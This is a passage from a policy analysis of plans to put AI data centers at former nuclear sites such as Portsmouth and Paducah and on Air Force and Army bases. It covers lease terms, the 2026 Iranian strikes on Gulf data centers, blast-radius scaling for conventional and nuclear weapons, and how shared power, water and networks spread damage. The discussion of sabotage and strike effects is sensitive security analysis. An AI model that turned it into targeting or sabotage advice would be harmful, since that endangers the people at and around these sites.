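The department did not name a tenant in July, and Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power contract. In late August, the department still had to complete leases at both sites, Pounds reported.

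| | Portsmouth, Ohio | Paducah, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 189 federal acres on lease; most buildings planned for private land | Federal |
| Data center developer | SB Energy, which will own the buildings | Brookfield |
| Tenant | OpenAI, for 20 years | None named |
| Chips | Nvidia to supply; owner not announced | Not announced |
| Power plants | Planned joint ownership by the Commerce Department and a Japanese state bank's affiliate | NextEra |
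| Computing capacity | About 8 GW | About 1.2 GW |
| Schedule | First 800 MW in 2028; complete in 2032 | Complete in 2031 or 2032 |
| Progress | Land cleared, no foundations in early November 2026 | Developer chosen July 2026 |

### Nuclear work that remains at the closed plants

Portsmouth made highly enriched uranium until the early 1990s, at first for warheads and later for naval reactors. Paducah enriched uranium only to low levels, partly to supply the other enrichment plants in the weapons complex. Neither plant now makes anything for warheads on an industrial scale, but workers still handle large amounts of uranium at both.

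The Energy Department projects that Paducah's cleanup will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News. Workers there still have to demolish buildings, take apart the machinery that held the uranium and treat a large plume of contaminated groundwater. Portsmouth's cleanup should continue into the 2030s, and the data center's builders will have to work around it. OpenAI hopes to use the department's existing water system, which would connect even the buildings on private land to the federal site.

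Both sites also store depleted uranium, the leftover material from enrichment, in steel cylinders. It is only weakly radioactive, but it is stored as uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air to release toxic hydrogen fluoride. Crews at Portsmouth have converted the contents of 4,500 cylinders to safer forms. The Department of Energy says this was more than 20 percent of the site's inventory, which would leave at most about 18,000 cylinders. Paducah has an even larger stock.

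In 2020 NNSA planned to use part of Portsmouth's conversion plant to prepare some of the depleted uranium for new warhead parts. This would be current weapons work, though small compared with the production at Savannah River or Y-12.

Uranium enrichment has resumed at Portsmouth. Centrus Energy, an American nuclear fuel company, runs a small plant there in buildings it leases from the department. The plant uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its lighter and heavier atoms and need far less electricity than gaseous diffusion. In October 2023 Centrus started using 16 centrifuges to enrich uranium to just under 20 percent, compared with the roughly 90 percent generally used in weapons. Many advanced reactor designs require this fuel.

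The department's contract called for 900 kilograms a year, and Centrus had delivered about that much in total by mid-2025. A large conventional reactor uses around 20 tonnes of less enriched fuel every year, so this is a demonstration plant, though it may grow. In January 2026 the department awarded a Centrus subsidiary $900 million to expand enrichment at Piketon. A data center anywhere on the federal site would be within about three miles of the centrifuges.

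The uranium Centrus has delivered was for advanced reactors, but its uranium could also be used for defense. NNSA makes tritium for warheads in civilian power reactors in Tennessee, which it fuels with uranium that is free of any promise to a foreign supplier that it will be used peacefully. Uranium from Urenco's plant in New Mexico comes with such a promise because the centrifuges there are a European design. Centrus's centrifuges are an American design, so NNSA could use its uranium to make the tritium that workers load at Savannah River.

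Data centers at Paducah may also have an enrichment plant nearby. In August 2025 the start-up General Matter leased 100 acres of the federal site to build one, and in January 2026 it received its own $900 million award. Like Centrus, General Matter mainly targets the reactor fuel market.

### A frontier laboratory's compute on former weapons land

The Ohio campus could become one of the most important AI facilities in the world. Nvidia counts the campus's first 4.25 gigawatts toward the roughly 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware that OpenAI has committed to use through 2030, so Portsmouth would hold about a third of that hardware. If Nvidia extends its support to the full 8 gigawatts, the share would rise to about half. OpenAI also has contracts for other companies' chips, so Portsmouth's share of its total compute would be lower. OpenAI's reasons for the lease include "frontier training" and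 growing demand for its products.

To an attacker trying to slow a leading AI laboratory, Portsmouth would therefore be a far more valuable target than Savannah River. On present plans, an attack on Portsmouth would also do far less harm to the nuclear arsenal. It could halt cleanup, damage uranium cylinders or stop a small fuel plant, but it would not interrupt the supply of tritium or warhead parts. Portsmouth is thus a poor example of AI compute protected by nearby nuclear weapons work, even though government announcements or news reports may describe both sites as former Cold War nuclear land.

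The difference could narrow if NNSA began buying uranium from Piketon for its tritium reactors or if the government used the data center itself for defense. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) raises the possibility of "dedicated support" for research that includes national security. Either change could happen without relocating any facilities, so a judgment about Portsmouth made in 2026 might not hold for the length of OpenAI's lease.

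## Commercial data centers on Air Force, Space Force and Army bases

The military's data center projects are less advanced than the one in Ohio. Since October 2025, the Air Force and the Army have offered developers land at 19 bases. By early December 2026 they had chosen companies for only two, Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and had not announced a signed lease for either. The Air Force's offers include a Space Force station in Alaska, because the Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force.

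### How an enhanced use lease works

Both services rely on Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets a military department lease out land that it does not currently need but wants to keep. The tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease, either in cash or by providing buildings, electricity or other services. In January 2026 the Army also used such a lease to bring a $1.3 billion munitions factory to Pine Bluff, Arkansas, according to The Texas Tribune.

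A data center project goes through seven steps:

1. The service publishes a solicitation with the parcels and the lease terms. In October 2025 the Air Force asked for data centers that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand and cost at least $500 million, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Request for Lease Proposal for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2025).
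2. Officials compare the proposals and select a company. The Air Force calls the winner a "potential lessee" and warns that it may never become a tenant. The Army reserves the right to reject every proposal, or to pick one that does not offer the highest payment.
3. The service and the company negotiate. In the Army's process these talks are exclusive, so no other developer can bid for the land while they last.
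4. Officials review the environmental effects. The Air Force starts this review once the company's plans are detailed enough and finishes it before signing a lease.
5. The two sides sign a ground lease, which covers the land but not the buildings.
6. The company builds the data center with its own money, then owns and operates it.
7. The company pays rent or provides services for as long as the lease lasts. Army tenants must then remove what they built and restore the land.

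A company has no right to build until the fifth step, and no project has publicly reached it. Carlyle and CyrusOne, the companies chosen for Fort Bliss and Dugway, are at the third step.

The Army told bidders that the main clauses of its lease were not negotiable but allowed further talks about how much the tenant would pay, according to the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026). Carlyle and CyrusOne are therefore probably negotiating mostly over payment, power and water.

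Leases from the first Air Force and Army offers would last up to 50 years. A company with a 50-year lease would replace its chips many times before it expired. Lenders would have to consider that the military usually keeps the power to revoke such leases. They also face the risk that rent may rise when the government reappraises the land, as an analyst at the investment bank Academy Securities pointed out in CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*.

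### The Air Force's first five bases

In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and Robins in Georgia. More than 2,100 of those acres are at Edwards, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*.

Edwards is in the Mojave Desert, and the land it is offering suits very large data centers. The seven parcels range from about 100 acres to more than 550. They lie just inside the base's perimeter, near transmission lines and away from populated areas, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. Davis-Monthan, by contrast, adjoins the city of Tucson. The land offered there is on the western edge of the base, the local television station KGUN reported, and protesters in the area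 were already fighting another large data center.

The Air Force asked for proposals by November 14, 2025 and expected to choose companies in January, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The Air Force seems to have kept the process open much longer. The companies in the selection process had until May 29, 2026 to make proposals for Arnold Air Force Base, and all of them declined, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. Miller, who works at the base, did not give their reasons.

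There is no public sign that the Air Force has selected a developer for any of the other four bases. It may have received good proposals and kept them private, but the date it set for a decision passed almost a year ago.

### The Air Force's Alaska offer

The Air Force began its second offer by asking companies in February 2026 whether they would want land in Alaska, according to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*. On April 10 it offered 4,700 acres in 12 parcels at three installations: Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Anchorage, Eielson Air Force Base near Fairbanks, and Clear Space Force Station in the interior (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*). It later moved the deadline for proposals from May 29 to June 29.

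The Air Force has not announced a developer there either. The data centers were still only plans in September 2026, according to *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026). The U.S. Space Force described the plan as "one or more" data centers across the three installations. Press reports often say there will be a dozen, but that is the number of parcels.

Electricity could limit that number. Demand on the grid that links Anchorage and Fairbanks peaks at less than a gigawatt. If the Air Force applied the 100-megawatt minimum from its first offer, 12 data centers would need at least 1.2 gigawatts. Developers would almost certainly have to build their own power plants.

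### Carlyle at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne at Dugway

The Army moved faster at first. In January 2026 it invited proposals for commercial data centers at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. A spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* that these would be the first data center leases on Army bases. Bidders had until February 23. On March 26 the Army announced that it had conditionally selected Carlyle, an investment firm, for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne, a data center company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway.

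The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) calls the selection "a major milestone" but says "the deal is not yet final." J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reports that neither lease was final eight months later.

Fort Bliss is the larger project. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, told reporters in April that the Army aimed to have about 100 megawatts of computing capacity there by the end of 2027. The Texas Tribune reported that he expected the whole complex to need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029. If Carlyle builds all of it, the campus will draw more power than the one planned at Paducah and about a third as much as the one in Ohio.

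The local grid could not support that. El Paso Electric, which serves the area, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generating capacity, and its customers have never used more than about 2.3 gigawatts at once. Army officials considered gas turbines the most likely source of power, but in April they had not decided who would build them or formally asked the utility for service. The Army also rated El Paso's water risk as "extremely high," and Fitzgerald promised that the data center would be "water neutral" without explaining how.

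The first date looks hard to meet because the Army still has to finish the environmental review and sign the lease before Carlyle can start building. In March, the Army announced that initial operation at Fort Bliss would come in fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. Fitzgerald's date of late 2027 already allowed up to three more months.

CyrusOne plans a 1-gigawatt data center at Dugway, to begin operating in fiscal year 2029. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* cites a Financial Times figure of $2 billion for each project. That amount can hardly cover more than a first phase, since the companies at Paducah expect to spend more than $100 billion on 1.8 gigawatts of data centers and the power plants to run them.

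Neither company trains AI models or has named a customer that would. The planned campuses are big enough for frontier training, but they could be used for ordinary commercial cloud computing instead.

The Army did not select anyone for Fort Hood or Fort Bragg in March, and both bases are on offer again. According to the contracting documents, one parcel at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and several at Fort Bragg are that close to civilian housing (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). Officials did not say whether the parcels' locations affected their decision.

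### The Army's November offer at nine bases

The Army issued a solicitation on November 19, 2026, the third round of the year under the Strategic Capital Initiative, a program to bring private investment into military infrastructure. The second round, in June, was only for power plants, at seven bases (Jamison, 2026, *Army Issues RFP for Commercial Power Generation Under Strategic Capital Initiative*). *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reported that the Army also had about 200 proposals that month from a call for industry ideas.

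Five of the nine sites are troop or training bases: Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Lewis-McChord in Washington, Fort Rucker in Alabama and Fort McCoy in Wisconsin. The other four handle ammunition or equipment: the Sierra depot in California, the Tooele depot in Utah, the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky and the Pine Bluff Arsenal. The nine sites offer thousands of acres in total (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). Leases would run for 25 years with a possible extension, Cook reports. Companies can tour the sites until December 17, and the Army cannot select anyone until after the January 18 proposal deadline.

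In January 2026 the Army wanted data centers and left bidders to explain how they would power them. In November it required a power plant and made the data center optional, according to *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (J News Network and Wilkins, 2026).

Under the Army's 14-day backup rule, a plant serving a base that draws 50 megawatts would have to supply 16,800 megawatt-hours, far more than a typical large battery farm stores. Developers would therefore need generators. The Army will consider gas turbines, fuel cells, nuclear reactors, and solar panels backed by a source that can run on demand. A gas plant would meet the rule only if its pipeline kept working through the emergency or the developer stored fuel on site.

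The Army also ranked the kinds of data center it wants. Its first choice is a hardened, physically isolated campus for Top Secret work, built to intelligence agencies' standards for rooms used to handle their most sensitive information. Its second choice is a very large data center for AI and other heavy computing, with a power usage effectiveness of 1.15 or less, meaning the site would use no more than 115 megawatts in total for every 100 megawatts of computing. Only the second kind resembles the campuses that AI companies use for frontier training. Few private customers would want to pay for Top Secret construction, so a company that built the first kind would depend mainly on the government for business.

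### Rent for the Air Force, computing for the Army

The Air Force mostly wants money for its land. It has asked for cash rent, although it suggested at Edwards that some of the value could go toward amenities such as gyms and chapels. It told developers that the data centers would "primarily support commercial use" and that it neither required nor guaranteed any military use. A unit that wanted to buy computing from a data center on its own base would need a separate agreement.

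The Army prefers payment in kind, which could include infrastructure, electricity or computing power, and developers may sell any remaining capacity, a spokesman told CoStar. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the data center for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. The Army is entitled to a percentage of capacity at both Fort Bliss and Dugway, according to Bisnow, but it has not published the figure. Even a 5 percent share of a 3-gigawatt campus would draw 150 megawatts, more than the Army expects the entire first phase at Fort Bliss to use for computing.

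The Army may have settled on this only gradually. Its January solicitation invited payment in cash, in kind or both, and gave the objective as "to maximize the financial return." By March, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll had called AI "a strategic asset for the Army" and described the data centers as critical to it. In April, officials spoke of using AI for drones and targeting. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, added that the data center could securely hold records such as soldiers' pay. In November, the Army put Top Secret campuses first.

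Analysts told CoStar that payment in computing makes a project's income harder to predict and value than ordinary rent would, which could make borrowing more expensive for developers. This form of payment would also give the Army a direct interest in keeping the data center running.

If a developer builds a power plant, the Air Force requires the right of first refusal on electricity during a grid outage, and it would negotiate the purchase separately. It has not published a minimum number of days that the plant must be able to power the base. At the nine Army bases, the Army requires a plant that can power the base for 14 days as a condition of the lease.

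If both services sign leases on these terms, a data center on an Air Force base might have no connection to the military except its lease. Part of a data center on an Army base would probably be used for military work, so a foreign government would have more reason to treat it as a military target.

### What the bases do

| Base | Main military work | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold, Tennessee | Wind tunnel, engine and rocket tests | No proposals |
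| Davis-Monthan, Arizona | Attack and rescue aircraft; storage of retired aircraft | No selection announced |
| Edwards, California | Flight tests of new and existing aircraft | No selection announced |
| McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst, New Jersey | Transport and refueling aircraft; Army Reserve training | No selection announced |
| Robins, Georgia | Aircraft repair and overhaul | No selection announced |
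| Elmendorf-Richardson, Alaska | Air defense fighters; Army airborne troops | No selection announced |
| Eielson, Alaska | F-35 fighters; refueling aircraft | No selection announced |
| Clear, Alaska | Missile-warning and missile-defense radars | No selection announced |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Armored division; air defense units | Exclusive talks with Carlyle |
| Dugway, Utah | Tests of defenses against chemical and biological weapons | Exclusive talks with CyrusOne |
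| Fort Bragg, North Carolina | Airborne division; special operations headquarters | Open to proposals, second offer |
| Fort Hood, Texas | Armored and cavalry units | Open to proposals, second offer |
| Fort Rucker, Alabama | Helicopter pilot training | Open to proposals |
| Lewis-McChord, Washington | Infantry; transport aircraft | Open to proposals |
| Fort McCoy, Wisconsin | Reserve training | Open to proposals |
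| Blue Grass, Kentucky | Ammunition storage | Open to proposals |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | Production of smoke and incendiary munitions | Open to proposals |
| Tooele, Utah | Ammunition storage | Open to proposals |
| Sierra, California | Storage and repair of vehicles and equipment | Open to proposals |

None of these bases has nuclear bombers on operational duty or land-based nuclear missiles. The bombers operate from Minot in North Dakota, Barksdale in Louisiana and Whiteman in Missouri. The missiles are in silos around Minot, Malmstrom in Montana and F.E. Warren in Wyoming. The Air Force has not offered land to data center developers at any of those five bases.

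Several of the offered bases support the nuclear forces in other ways. The Air Force tests the B-21, its new nuclear-capable bomber, at Edwards. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025) includes a 2024 photograph of a B-2 from a test squadron there. The bombers at Edwards are test aircraft, and the first operational B-21s are to go to Ellsworth in South Dakota. Engineers at Arnold test rocket motors for land-based missiles. At Lewis-McChord, an airlift unit trains to transport nuclear weapons and their parts. Destroying any of these three bases would hinder the nuclear forces over time but would not stop the United States from launching its weapons.

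### The radars at Clear

Clear has the most direct nuclear role of the 19 bases. It has had missile-warning radars since the early 1960s, when the United States built a chain of them to watch for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. The current warning radar is a building with two large, flat faces covered in antennas. Operators steer its beams electronically instead of turning a dish, so they can follow many objects at once. It can detect warheads roughly 3,000 miles away and also tracks satellites.

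The missile warning system uses two kinds of sensor so that a fault in one does not cause a false alarm. Satellites detect the heat of a launch within about a minute. Radars such as the one at Clear detect the missile or its warheads several minutes later, when they rise above the horizon, and help to show where they will land. Commanders in Colorado compare data from both before telling the president that an attack is under way. The radar at Clear is therefore part of nuclear command and control, and an attack that disabled it might look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

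A newer radar at Clear, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, is used mainly for missile defense. It uses a shorter wavelength than the warning radar and produces a more detailed picture, which helps operators tell a warhead from the decoys and debris traveling with it and direct interceptor missiles at the warhead. Most of the interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles are at Fort Greely, on the other side of Fairbanks.

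Clear covers only 11,500 acres, about 18 square miles. A circle of that area would be less than five miles across, so a data center there would probably be within a few miles of both radars. At Savannah River, by comparison, the data center could be up to a dozen miles from the tritium plant.

The Air Force told bidders that it would favor proposals that "minimize and mitigate impact and risk" to its missions. At Clear, a developer would have to show that a large data center and its power plant would not interfere with the radars' reception or electricity supply. This requirement could rule out some of the land on offer, even without considering possible enemy action.

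## What an attack on a co-located data center would damage

An attack on a data center at Savannah River or Clear could damage its government neighbor in two ways. An explosion or fire could reach the neighbor, or the attack could disable something both sites depend on, such as a power line. A few miles of empty land would help protect against a blast but not against the loss of a shared electricity supply. An attack on the base or the weapons plant could harm the data center in the same ways.

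### The 2026 attacks on data centers in the Gulf

None of the planned campuses is running yet, so the closest evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel have fought with Iran since early 2026. On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the drone attack as the first documented case of a deliberate military attack on commercial data centers.

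AWS reported that Iranian strikes on its data centers caused structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Two of the three groups of data centers that AWS runs in the UAE went offline (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Mobile and phone banking failed intermittently at two large banks. Careem, a taxi and delivery app, needed 48 hours to restore its services fully (Inverarity, *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, 2026). *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

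AWS designs its network to survive the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones," all within 60 miles of one another but far enough apart that a single accident should not disable two of them (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The design assumes that most of a region will keep working. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. On September 15 AWS acknowledged that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic reports that most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

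On July 21 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) announced that it had fired cruise missiles at the Bahrain site. The next day the attack had not been independently confirmed, and Amazon's cloud region there was already offline, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). By August, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported the attack as fact and counted at least five data centers in the Middle East that Iran or the United States had hit. One strike, on March 11, hit a data center in Tehran that held IRGC salary records, according to CSIS.

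Iran has given more than one reason for attacking data centers in the Gulf. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iran's Fars news agency described the March attack in Bahrain as a deliberate attempt to find out how such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. The German technology site heise cautioned in *Iran* that this might be a justification invented after accidental hits. In July the IRGC called the Bahrain site the "digital eye" of US Central Command, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran*, but it also presented the attack as retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant.

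Kahn notes that the US military runs some work on AWS, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's Claude models, but nobody has shown that these buildings handled any of it. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they did. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, probe or disrupt military computing, and make ordinary people feel the war. A researcher at Georgia Tech thinks the attacks may have been part of a wider effort to punish the UAE for its ties to the United States. If so, Iran was willing to hit a data center because of its American owner and economic value. An attacker with those motives would be just as interested in a commercial campus in Ohio as in one on an Army base.

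The Bahrain damage in March shows that a strike can harm a data center by landing near it. Data centers on bases would face this risk whenever an enemy attacked the base. An investigation of satellite images found more than 115 Iranian missile and drone strikes on 26 sites, causing billions of dollars in losses, according to AP's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026). In mid-November Gulf governments were still intercepting Iranian missiles and drones, Alashray (2026) reported in *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*. Bases in the continental United States are much farther from any likely enemy, but a data center on one would still be close to other potential targets.

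### How far a blast reaches

A much more powerful explosion reaches only somewhat farther than a smaller one. The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy released, or yield. Tests have confirmed this up to the megaton range, according to Glasstone and Dolan (1977), in *Air Blast Phenomena in Air and Surface Bursts*, a chapter of the standard American textbook on nuclear weapons effects. As a formula:

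distance₂ = distance₁ × (yield₂ ÷ yield₁)^(1/3)

A thousandfold increase in yield therefore gives ten times the distance.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, gives blast damage distances for a 1-megaton explosion 8,000 feet above the ground. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. These distances scale with the cube root of the yield, so for a 100-kiloton weapon, which has a tenth of the yield, they shrink to about 46 percent of the original. A conventional warhead with half a ton of explosive, roughly what a large cruise missile carries, has one two-millionth of the yield, which shrinks them to about 0.8 percent.

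| Pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi) | Typical damage | 1 megaton | 100 kilotons | Half a ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Levels reinforced concrete buildings | 1.3 km | 0.6 km | 10 m |
| 10 | Collapses most factories and commercial buildings | 4.8 km | 2.2 km | 40 m |
| 5 | Destroys typical houses and lightly built commercial buildings | 7.0 km | 3.2 km | 55 m |
| 3 | Blows away the walls of typical steel-frame buildings | 9.5 km | 4.4 km | 75 m |
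| 1 | Damages structures and sends glass flying | 18.6 km | 8.6 km | 150 m |

The last two columns assume that the explosion's height above the ground shrinks in the same proportion as the distances. The true distances for the half-ton conventional warhead are about a quarter greater than shown, because chemical explosives put nearly all their energy into blast, while nuclear weapons put in only about half.

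If a half-ton warhead hit a data center 5 kilometers (about 3 miles) from a nuclear plant, the blast pressure would fall to 1 psi within about 200 meters, even after the correction. The plant is 25 times farther away. Fragments can fly beyond the damaging blast, but usually only for hundreds of meters. The explosion would not damage the plant unless the missile went badly astray.

A 100-kiloton weapon has 200,000 times the yield of half a ton of TNT, and its blast produces the same pressure nearly 60 times as far away. At 5 kilometers the pressure would be roughly 2.5 psi, enough to break windows, damage roofs and light walls, and bring down power lines. Thick concrete buildings would probably stand. The explosion's heat could also start fires, and the distance it reaches does not follow the cube-root rule used for blast.

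The damage to nearby facilities would depend heavily on their distance from the data center. One of the Oak Ridge parcels is two miles from the national laboratory, where a 100-kiloton explosion would produce a blast pressure of about 5 psi. The parcels are six to eight miles from the Y-12 weapons plant, where the pressure would be below 1 psi. The plot at Savannah River could be anywhere from two or three miles to a dozen miles from the tritium plant, so the same weapon might wreck light buildings there or only break a few windows. A 1-megaton explosion would damage structures over almost that entire range.

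A Shahed drone carries around 50 kilograms of explosive, a tenth of the load in the example, and its blast pressure falls to 1 psi within about 90 meters. So the drone that damaged the AWS site in Bahrain, or its debris, probably came down very close to the building.

Destroying a whole campus with conventional weapons would take more than one missile. The Fort Bliss plot covers 1,384 acres, about 5.6 square kilometers, and one half-ton warhead would damage only a small part of it. An attacker might fire dozens of missiles, and each one would add to the risk that a missile malfunctions or an interceptor knocks it off course toward a neighbor. But an attacker who wanted only to interrupt the computing could usually use fewer weapons, which would put the neighbors at less risk. Losing some cooling equipment could take a data center fully offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment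 researcher whom Kahn quotes.

### What could carry the damage farther

Power is the most important link between a data center and its host base. If both draw on the same substation or transmission line, damage to that equipment cuts off both. Damage to the data center alone could also cut power to other customers. When a gigawatt campus shuts down suddenly, generators are left producing a gigawatt that nobody is using, and protective equipment may disconnect other customers unless operators or automatic controls reduce the supply within seconds. An attack on the base's power supply could also shut down the data center, although a campus with its own power plant might keep running.

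The developer's power plant would help the base during an ordinary grid failure, in line with the Army's 14-day rule. But an attacker could also target the plant to stop the data center. If the base had given up its old generators to save money, the same attack would eliminate its backup power. Keeping the generators would leave the base no worse off than before the tenant arrived.

Data centers use **water** for cooling, and every site needs it for fighting fires. In its 2025 request for information, the Department of Energy listed water supplies designed for 30 million gallons a day at Paducah and 40 million at Portsmouth. Systems of that size could serve both a data center and the cleanup work, but a break in a shared main could then interrupt both. Cleanup crews can usually stop work safely for a few days. An operating reactor can't go that long without cooling, so reactors have their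 own emergency cooling supplies.

**Roads and staff** connect the sites more loosely. The old uranium plants have plenty of room for traffic, with 54 miles of road and 12 miles of railroad at Portsmouth alone. A small base with a few gates has less. A large fire at a data center could block weapons plant workers' route to work or draw away the fire crews that both sites rely on. A toxic leak at a nuclear site could also force a data center to evacuate. The computers might run for a while unattended, but technicians could not repair faults.

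The data center would also bring civilians close to military targets. Under the law of war, governments must take all feasible precautions to protect the civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. UNIDIR asks whether this duty could require them to physically separate civilian data centers from military ones. Lawyers have not settled this, but leasing base land to a commercial company moves the two closer together.

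Computer networks can carry damage over any distance. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread through corporate networks and paralyzed the Danish shipping company Maersk. A base and a commercial data center on the same land should have no reason to connect their internal networks. But they may still share a fiber-optic route, a contractor with access to both, or the controls of a power plant, and an attack on one could reach the other through any of these, whether or not the attacker intended it.

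The Army also plans to use part of the **computing capacity** on its bases. Losing it would hurt the Army whether the data center stood beside the headquarters or 20 miles away. The Army could limit the harm by keeping spare capacity and copies of its data elsewhere, as most AWS customers in the Gulf were able to do. Records kept only at Fort Bliss could be lost permanently, like the data that AWS held only in Bahrain.

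Moving a frontier training run would be harder than moving a bank's records. A developer can store copies of the model's weights anywhere, but it can continue the run only at another campus with enough free chips. If an attacker disabled one of its largest campuses, the developer would therefore probably lose more computing than the Gulf outages suggest.

### When an attack could release radioactive material

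A data center contains no significant radioactive material, so an attack on one can cause radioactive contamination only if it also damages something that does, or if the weapon is nuclear.

A conventional explosion could release radioactive material only by breaking open a container or starting a fire where the material is. Based on the blast figures, a missile that hit the data center as intended would not break open a container several kilometers away. A fire would have to spread across the land between the two sites, and in most cases crews would have hours to stop it. A missile that strayed into a nuclear building would be much more dangerous, and the result would depend on what the building held.

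Tritium gas disperses quickly, but in a fire it combines with oxygen to form radioactive water, which the body absorbs far more easily than the gas. Plutonium is most dangerous when inhaled as fine dust, so a fire would be worse than a break in its container alone. The depleted uranium in the cylinders at Portsmouth and Paducah is mainly a chemical hazard.

Cutting off electricity could also release radioactive material, though only at some facilities and usually slowly. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and if all cooling failed for long enough, the fuel could melt. Operators must replace water that evaporates from used-fuel pools. Older fuel in dry steel and concrete casks cools by the natural movement of air and needs no power. Operators plan for outages with backup generators and fuel to run them, so an attack on a shared power line would cause contamination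 only if several other protections failed too.

A nuclear reactor built to power the data center, as NNSA eventually expects at Savannah River, would change the risk more than any of the existing facilities. Gas turbines can burn and explode but leave no radioactive contamination. A reactor's fuel becomes intensely radioactive after it has run for a while, and the reactor might be a few hundred meters from the computers instead of several kilometers. Its concrete containment would offer some protection, and some new designs can cool themselves without outside power. But a missile aimed at the data center could land close enough to threaten the reactor, and an attacker might target the reactor itself to cut the data center's power.

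A strike on a nuclear project does not always release radioactive material. Darkhovin, the Iranian plant that the United States hit in July, was still under construction, and a reactor normally receives its fuel only near the end of construction. The same would apply to a reactor being built at Savannah River.

A nuclear explosion on or near the ground digs a crater and lifts radioactive debris that falls back as fallout, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. An explosion higher above the ground than the radius of its fireball produces negligible immediate fallout. A high burst would also cause more widespread damage to a data center, which is a large and fairly fragile target. A ground burst would spread fallout across the surrounding country even if the data center were far from any nuclear site. If it also struck stored reactor fuel, it would add long-lived radioactive material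 to the debris and could leave the land unusable for longer.

### Which attacks co-location makes worse

| Attack on the data center | Likely result there | Effect on a neighbor several kilometers away | Added damage from co-location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Stolen data, spoiled training or a shutdown | None unless the two share networks, controls or power | Usually none |
| Sabotage | Fire, broken equipment or cut cables | Loss of power, water or communications if they share them | Small to serious, depending on what they share |
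| Precise conventional strike | Destruction of part of the campus | No blast damage; the same outages as sabotage | Usually little; more if a reactor stands beside the computers |
| Nuclear strike | Destruction of most or all of the campus | Light to severe blast damage, fires and possibly fallout | Large within a few kilometers |

Co-location does the most physical harm in a nuclear attack because one weapon could damage both sites. But the extra damage may be smaller than it appears, because an enemy already willing to use nuclear weapons against the United States might well attack a warhead plant directly. In that case, co-location would add only the loss of the data center. The plant would be damaged because of the data center only if the enemy had otherwise meant to spare it.

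Short of nuclear war, co-location is most likely to matter through sabotage. A saboteur trying only to delay a training run could cut a cable or damage a substation and leave the base without power. The harm would depend on choices that the government and the developers have yet to make, such as whether to build separate power lines and whether to keep the base's own generators.

A precise missile strike on a data center would look much more serious at a weapons plant than at a commercial campus, but with several kilometers between the data center and the plant, it would do nearly the same damage. A theft of model weights over the internet would also look much more serious at a weapons plant while doing nearly the same damage. At Savannah River, the largest change in the damage a conventional strike could do may come years after the data center opens, when Amentum replaces the gas turbines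 with a reactor.

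## Whether compute on nuclear target lists adds escalation risk

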